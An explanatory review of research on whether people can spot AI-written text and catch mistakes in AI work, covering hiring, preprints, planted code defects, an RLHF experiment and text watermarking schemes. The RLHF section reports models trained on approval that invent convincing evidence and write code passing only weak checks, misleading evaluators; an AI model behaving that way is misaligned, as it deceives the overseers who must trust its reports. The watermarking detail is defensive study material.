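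Other professionals in the review did no better. Forty-five licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice in answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions. Eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not pick out the AI-written personal statements among applications for training posts. Groups this small may have had some ability that the tests could not detect, but 600 online workers in another test also could not distinguish AI text from human text.

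Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate how likely short pieces of news were to come from a human and, separately, how likely they were to be legitimate. On average, they gave human and machine text almost the same score for origin, and no model's text stood out. People who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 pieces, then declined after about 30, when tired participants increasingly answered "fake".

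This study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 98% of the pieces were machine-made, so if people saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. That sample can rule out a large difference in the scores, but not a modest one. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people making at least five judgments each would have produced more than 5,000. The models were also old by 2026. OpenAI released the newest, GPT-4o, in 2024. Still, the result agrees with the lecturers' poor scores, and it held even for the smallest models in the study.

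### Readers who know what to look for

Readers who use AI for their own writing do better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such readers were highly accurate at detecting AI text without special training, even when someone had altered it to sound more human. They noticed stock vocabulary and sentence patterns, but also tone and a lack of originality. One responded "Hello, AI" to an essay's conclusion in which a "testament" served as a beacon of hope.

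These readers had presumably seen enough AI prose to learn its habits, much as participants in the euro experiments improved after handling some counterfeits. So the averages for untrained readers show only how well people do without that experience, not that the texts are indistinguishable.

Developers can easily train away stock phrases, so the skill of spotting AI text might not work on newer models. The best recent evidence is from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which found that leading AI models, given a simple question and a single text, identified AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. They could often name the company whose model had written a story, news article or opinion piece, in a collection from 34 models and 11 companies. They had more trouble with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reasons they gave matched features of AI text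 that earlier researchers had described.

Recent AI text therefore still differs from human text by enough that a good detector can often classify a single piece. This doesn't show that frequent users can still see the difference, because a detector may pick up patterns that no human reader would notice. The match with known features makes it plausible that they can, but only a new test with people would show whether they do.

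Even a reader with this skill learns only about a text's origin, and not whether the text is any good.

### Polished research papers

Good writing is a more plausible sign of quality, since an author who understands a subject can usually explain it precisely. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this link still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) from the archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024.

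The researchers first worked out which authors had used AI. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used those frequencies to estimate what share of the sentences in each later abstract a model had changed, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if the share was above 10%.

They then measured how complex each abstract was, using a standard readability formula with the sign reversed:

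complexity = 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) − 206.835

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −29. With two syllables per word, it scores −12, so a preference for longer words raises the score considerably. The researchers measured quality only for preprints posted since 2023, by recording whether a journal or conference had published them after peer review by June 2024.

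More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The AI-assisted abstracts were also more complex on average. An editor who still favoured complex writing would therefore favour AI-assisted papers in general and, among those, the ones least likely to pass peer review.

The reversal appeared in all three archives and remained after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting. It also appeared in the review scores of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Promotional words, such as those stressing a paper's novelty, showed the same pattern. The pattern was much less clear for sentence length alone, so the effect seems to come mainly from vocabulary.

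Publication is a doubtful measure of quality here, because reviewers also see the writing. Before 2023, elaborate prose may have impressed them more than the research deserved. Since then, some may have marked down sound papers because they dislike prose that sounds machine-written. Either reaction would help produce the reversal even if the underlying science had not changed. The ICLR scores have the same weakness. A better test would use a measure that does not depend on style, such as whether other scientists can reproduce the results.

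Some papers also had little time to get through peer review by June 2024, and the researchers missed some publications. They hand-checked 50 SSRN papers that they had counted as unpublished and found that five had been published. The missed publications probably matter less, since they would have to be related to both AI use and writing style to create a reversal.

The detector examines only abstracts and misses AI text that the author has edited heavily. Kusumegi and colleagues found that its results had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another published method, partly because that method flags only the most heavily AI-written text. The detector also sorts papers by their choice of words, and the complexity score depends on the length of those words, so the two measurements are not fully independent. Among papers labelled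 AI-assisted, the most complex may be those where the model did most of the writing and the author checked least.

According to the study, complex AI language often disguises weak research. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that readers can no longer treat elaborate prose as a good sign unless they know how the author produced it. The study covers models up to mid-2024, and later ones could have changed the pattern again.

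### Tailored job applications

Job applications can be studied more closely because employers' choices show how much they value a sign. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers apply with an asking price and a brief proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click, and employers can't see who used it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, they had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, correct English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, but scored zero if the proposal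 was almost identical to another by the same person. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort averaged only about a minute and a half, but employers could still learn something from it. This is Spence's signalling model, with a few minutes of writing in place of years of education.

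Galdin and Silbert estimated the value of tailoring as the cut in asking price that would improve an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the score. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release with the months from late March 2024.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
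| Value to employers of a typical increase in the score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a typical increase in reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in five-star completions per extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

Proposal scores varied more than before, and proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. Employers could still see differences between proposals, but could no longer use them to predict who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, more effort now went with a lower score. Time spent on an application still predicted a good result, but employers couldn't see how much time each applicant had spent.

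These results come from recorded applications and hiring decisions, though they compare two periods in which other things also changed. Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulation. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, estimated each applicant's ability from their effort and asking price, and then removed written proposals from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Nobody has observed these shifts in actual hiring. The simulation also goes further than the real market, where employers still valued a typical increase in the score at $14.85.

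*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site with a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in wording between a proposal and the job post. It covered about five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 51%, and the link with a job offer fell by 79%. Only 17% of the proposals came from the tool, although applicants may also have used ChatGPT. Because employers could not tell which proposals were AI-written, a minority of them could reduce the value of all tailored proposals.

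The tool seemed to help individual applicants at first, raising their chance of a callback by an estimated 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%, but the estimate is uncertain and the benefit faded after two months. Weaker writers improved their proposals most. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking the tool's button.

A randomised experiment in the Netherlands found a milder effect. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, and gave some of them access to ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company judged each letter without knowing about the experiment. Letters from the ChatGPT group scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and the weakest letters improved most, but students in that group were no more likely to get an interview.

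ChatGPT mostly improved the opening and closing paragraphs of the students' application letters, but recruiters cared more about clarity and about why the applicant wanted the job. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. It did not noticeably improve the section on motivation, even though most students asked it for help there. Good writing may therefore keep its value as a sign for longer where it depends on personal facts that a model does not have. However, the students used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might have drawn out those facts by asking better questions. The experiment also covered only 137 letters, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

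In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying those written with AI. Some recruiters learned which letters had AI help, while others knew only that some did. Those who knew which letters had AI help gave higher ratings to strong letters written without it, and were more likely to want to interview the writers. They gave no such advantage to weak or average letters. Recruiters apparently still valued good writing when they knew it was done without AI, but they could not tell that from the letter itself.

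### What checkers use instead

Galdin and Silbert found that employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation as tailoring lost value. The site ranks applicants by a score based mainly on their past work and reviews, and this score became about 65% more valuable to employers. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller change. The link between ranking and callbacks grew by only 5%, and the link with job offers didn't change. Cui and colleagues' data end in 2023, so employers may have needed longer to adjust. The two studies also cover different jobs and measure reputation differently.

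The growing volume of applications probably pushed employers the same way. The average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The site lists applicants with good records first, so employers may never read the proposals further down.

Newcomers have the most to lose from this. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had not yet won a job on the site. A tailored proposal had been one of their few ways to stand out, and they cannot earn reviews until somebody hires them. Able applicants with short records lose more than weak ones because they had more to show. Employers may lose less, at least for now. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or freelancers completed, but that does not show whether employers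 hired the best applicants. First-time job seekers and university applicants may have no reviews for anyone to consult instead.

In science, the equivalent of a review score is a well-known name or university. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on such marks of status as writing becomes less informative, though they did not measure this. Such a shift would hurt some of the people whom AI has helped most. Authors who began using AI posted more papers than similar authors who did not, and the increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv. Many of them had presumably spent a lot of time writing in a second language. AI now helps them write fluent English, but they could lose some of that benefit if editors judged them by their institution instead.

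Some journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent this, but AI may weaken that protection too. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that leading models can often name a text's author, particularly a well-known one. A reviewer could then use a model to identify a famous author, while an unknown author would remain anonymous.

Another response is to limit how much anyone can submit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) and said that moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

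One month is too short to judge the cap, but there is reason to expect only a small effect on the total number of submissions. The arXiv authors followed by Kusumegi and colleagues posted an average of 2.4 papers in 2022, and those who took up AI added less than one a year, while the cap allows 24. It can stop a few people from submitting dozens of papers, but not thousands of people from each submitting one more. Unlike reputation, it treats newcomers and famous professors alike. The honest researchers most likely to reach the limit are those who upload papers for a whole group.

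Neither reputation nor a cap shows whether the work at hand is good. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes more direct alternatives. For valuable jobs, employers could talk to applicants live and perhaps test them. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Both take more of the employer's time than reading a proposal, and a trial costs money even if it goes badly. But someone with no reviews can pass a trial, and the employer gets actual work to examine.

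## Do reviewers catch mistakes in AI work that looks finished?

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. A quarter said they compared it with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until something looks suspicious may not check an answer that contains only hard-to-spot errors.

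*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In studies where researchers gave people AI work containing known errors, even those who knew they were supposed to check it often missed at least half of the errors.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one that visibly failed and included a comment pointing out the problem. Participants had to run the automatic checks on every program and were told that these covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correctness. Before submitting a program, they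 could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would still appear to owe $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this mistake, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the program was right to ignore cancelled charges. To catch the mistake, participants had to test a refund or notice the error in the code.

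They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall.

| What the program did wrong | Fixed | Average time (minutes) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Treated tags such as "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Kept a member's first-listed waiting-list request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
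| Kept a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Dropped people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.1 |

The hardest defect was one extra character, a "less than or equal to" sign where the program needed "less than". The fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% across defects, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

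In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but the extra checking was often general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Of the 43 defects left in the finished programs, 34 remained because participants never did anything that would expose them. Participants produced evidence of another five but did not recognise it, and they recognised the other four but failed to fix them.

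Participants were about as likely to do extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement in the second round seems to have come from better checks. By then they had seen the results of their first three programs, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom learn so quickly which of their approvals were mistakes, so they may not improve as fast.

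### Confidence and accuracy

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so asking these reviewers how sure they were would have helped a manager very little in telling which programs worked.

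Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Some of the difference may come from hindsight, because finding a defect would make a check feel thorough.

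*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs, because there is less to read. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, though their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well participants told faulty assertions from correct ones, of about 0.6.

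One faulty assertion shows why this is difficult. It was meant to check a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion has to avoid comparing a number with itself, but the AI model made it skip every pair of equal numbers. If the list contained the number 2 twice, the function would correctly report a close pair and the assertion would raise an error. A reader can easily see that the assertion needs an exclusion and overlook that this one excludes too much.

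Plain-English explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Participants did worse with poor explanations than with good ones, yet they were more confident with poor explanations than with none (4.25 versus 3.99). The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably write fewer faulty ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining faults would be easier or harder to spot.

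### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on reviewers' approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In the usual version of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

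The researchers used two tasks, one in reading and one in programming. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study found that people usually tested a program with two or three simple examples, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a standard set.

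Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
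| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

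After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the obvious faults that people looked for first. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier version.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They report that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage during training, and estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The reading model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it,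 so training could improve almost nothing except the persuasiveness of the writing.

The researchers repeated the training with the general-preference reward, but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the better-trained model's remaining mistakes would be unusually convincing.

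In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued that the setup was realistic because many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and busy raters cannot read a long source for every answer. Both points are reasonable, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about models whose developers supply the necessary information.

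The programming result is more reliable. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Only ten evaluators took part, though nine of them made more mistakes on the later programs. Because the model was rewarded for passing easy tests, the experiment mainly shows that a model trained to pass a weak check can also get past people who use a similar check.

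Training models directly on whether their answers are right seems to help. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Another possible remedy, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, failed. Such a detector had been almost perfect at identifying faulty code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but a similar one did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment.

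### Experts checking an AI judge

People also miss errors for reasons other than tight time limits. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and the reasons for them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

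The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the sound scores, a sensitivity of about 1.1. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They therefore missed 45% of the largest errors possible on this scale, which are equivalent to giving the worst possible video the best possible score.

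Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately when they scored the videos alone. A single researcher, who had also seen the AI's comments, decided on the correct scores. Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus, but some apparent misses may still have been disagreements about the score.

The experts changed their scores in only about a fifth of cases, whether or not the researchers had altered the AI's score. Keeping their scores was often the right response to a planted error, because they had already judged the video before seeing the AI's score. But the AI was sometimes right when all the experts were wrong. In a video about cell division, it noticed that the narrator had put DNA copying in the wrong phase, an error all 12 experts had missed.

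### Skill, time and recent failures

Skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough, because the 36 participants included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Frequent users of AI agents were not detectably better than others at finding mistakes in AI code, although people who often use ChatGPT for writing are better at recognising AI text. Knowing a model's habits helps people recognise its work, but they need to understand the task to find mistakes in it.

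Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to correcting the program and testing it again after they caught the defect. More time also did not always help. The refund task was the quickest on average and had the most defects fixed, while the task with back-to-back classes was the second slowest and had the fewest.

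How participants spent the time may matter more. When they fixed a defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong, but the recordings can't confirm this.

A recent failure may also make people check more carefully, and one success may be enough to relax them again. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9.1%).

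But participants also caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure made people especially trusting, but the low figure could also be partly chance, since all 11 results came from six people. Across all the silent defects that came after a visible failure, participants caught 40%, almost the same as before it.

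If visible failures put people on guard, people could check better models less carefully because those models fail visibly less often. Interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment give this some support. One person said they became more careful after an AI model cited an article that did not exist. Another said they stopped examining a system's work once they knew it was doing a good job.

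### Listing the requirements

Participants in the coding experiment were much more successful once they checked a specific requirement of the task, producing evidence of the defect in 35 of the 40 cases where they did so. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, tested that requirement and saw the program fail. This suggests that a list of requirements could help reviewers decide what to test.

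Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to build such a list into the display people use to check an agent's work. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated the youth ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed.

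The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. However, they spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the checklist, compared with seven with the flowchart and five with the explanation. Each summary also came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

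People who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this mistake, because a sensible sequence of steps can hide an error in one of them.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this display and half with the ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. They found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly approved an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

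The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong, so a reviewer who relied on the ticks was accepting the agent's account of its own work. A checklist is more useful if the reviewer tests each requirement or gets the result from a source independent of the agent.

### The same reviewers, newer models

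No published experiment seems to have followed the same reviewers across several generations of AI models, so we don't know whether people let through more or fewer errors as models improve. Experiments with planted errors measure only the share of errors that people miss, because the researchers choose how many to plant.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing how people review a better model, because the same people judged a model's work before and after training. But the training did not make the model noticeably more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third, but they also changed the participants, the questions and the display.

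A proper test would give the same people work from several successive models on comparable tasks. The errors would have to be the models' own, and the researchers would need to find them independently of the reviewers. They would also have to present the work in random order. Participants in the coding experiment nearly doubled their fix rate within one session, so if everyone saw the oldest model's work first, their improvement could hide the effect of the newer models.

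## Can the tools that make copies be made to mark or refuse them?

Central banks rely on cashiers to spot counterfeit notes, but they have also persuaded companies that make copiers, printers and imaging software to build safeguards into their products. Many colour copiers and some computer programs now stop when they detect a banknote, and many colour laser printers hide a code on each page so that police can trace a counterfeit to a machine. AI companies do something similar when they hide a statistical pattern in the text and images their models produce.

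These measures only help establish where something came from. A mark showing that an AI agent wrote a program would not have helped the programmers who missed that the program handled refunds incorrectly.

### Machines that refuse to copy

Many banknotes have tiny rings in their background, each about a millimetre wide. If a colour copier detects five rings in a particular arrangement, it refuses to copy the note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found the pattern in 2002 while testing a copier that would not reproduce banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because the rings on a euro note reminded him of Orion. Central banks and copier makers must have agreed on the pattern, but they did not announce it and have kept the detection details secret. The check intrudes little on users' privacy, since a copier can recognise the rings without recording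 who is using it.

Central banks later extended the idea to computers. Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* traces the work to a study group on copiers and scanners that the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up in the early 1990s. The study group became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which says that in May 2000 the governors approved a system to deter counterfeiting on home computers. According to *About CBCDG*, 36 central banks now belong to the group.

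The Counterfeit Deterrence System followed in 2004. The issuer embeds a digital watermark from the company Digimarc in the note's artwork. A participating product stops when someone tries to reproduce the note, shows a message and directs the user to a website about the rules for copying money. People with a legitimate use for a picture of a note can get the picture from the central bank or another authority.

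Hardware and software makers joined voluntarily, and not always openly. In January 2004, users of Adobe's image editor Photoshop discovered that the new version would not open pictures of some banknotes, and Adobe confirmed that it had added the central banks' detection software without telling customers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says the technology cannot track what anyone does with a computer, which is plausible because a program can block an image without reporting it.

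It is hard to say how much counterfeiting these blocks prevent, because people who give up leave no fake notes to count. The chairman of the group's executive committee called Digimarc a major contributor to its success, but he said so while welcoming the renewal of the company's contract. Canadian police still recorded tens of thousands of ink-jet counterfeits in 2025, so some forgers evidently have equipment that does not stop them. The blocks probably work best against casual counterfeiters.

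### Printers that mark every page

Many colour laser printers cover each page with yellow dots too small and faint to notice, but don't refuse to print anything. In 2005, a team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, broke one version of the dot code by comparing test pages sent in by supporters. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots from one line of Xerox printers gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number.

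The code is simple enough to read by hand. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that these printers repeat a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows across the page. In each column, the seven lower rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the rows that have a dot, so 65 has dots in the rows for 64 and 1. As a check, the printer adds a dot in the top row whenever the column would otherwise have an even number of dots. The column for 65 therefore gets a third dot, and a reader who finds only two knows that one is missing. Serial number 00654321 takes four columns, which read 00, 65, 43 and 21. Blue light makes the yellow dots look black, and a magnifying glass is usually enough to see them.

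*Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on government documents, traces the system to the early 1990s, when European central banks feared that cheap colour printing would lead to mass counterfeiting and manufacturers feared that governments would restrict their products. A Japanese trade association, which represented most of the industry, proposed a "voluntary arrangement" that seems to have begun in 1993. Each manufacturer had its machines print dots on their pages and sent the association a yearly list of codes. Police scanned a counterfeit into a program called BITMAP, which identified the manufacturer, and the manufacturer then identified the machine. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the program.

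The public had no say in this. Xerox had admitted providing the dots to the government but indicated that only the Secret Service could read them. The Secret Service acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers and said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting. EFF objected that no law limited the government to that use, and that the dots could expose people who write political pamphlets anonymously.

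The dots reduce users' privacy far more than the copier's rings do, because they appear on ordinary pages as well as on counterfeits. By 2007 the European police agency Europol was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros. Police had therefore extended the system well beyond the purpose for which central banks had requested it. The figure is not evidence that they were pursuing dissidents, since some of the other documents may also have been forgeries.

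### A watermark in the choice of words

The company that runs an AI model can mark the output in a similar way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes how the software picks the token.

The simplest well-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists look random and change with the preceding token, so no word is favoured throughout and a reader notices nothing. A detector that has the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens,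 without access to the model. It then computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens in the text. Someone writing without the key would use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how far the count is above what chance would produce.

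Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. An unmarked text would have about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The z-score is therefore 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose a threshold of 4, which about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would exceed.

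Longer texts are easier to detect. When 65% of the tokens are green, a 100-token text scores only 3.0 and escapes detection, while a 400-token text scores 6.0.

In one of the paper's main tests, the software multiplied the odds of green tokens by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", and "Obama" is red, the chance of a green alternative rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but it also adds almost no detectable signal where the next word is nearly certain.

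In that test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token texts. The average text had about 160 green tokens, far above the threshold of roughly 128. Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable, often passages the model had memorised. It missed none of the least predictable three-quarters of texts. The model was small and is now old, so today's systems may do better or worse.

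Repetition can distort the detector's count. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name 30 times adds 30 green tokens. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID for text and images

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token (a word or part of a word) through a tournament, rather than simply favouring those on a list. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, then uses the key and the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It pairs the candidates and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners again with new scores, and repeats this until one token is left.

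A single round with two candidates shows why this need not change how often the model uses each word overall. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and two words are drawn. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins if it is drawn at least once, which happens 75% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins 25% of the time, and if they are equal, 50%. Over many contexts these average 50%, the same as without a watermark.

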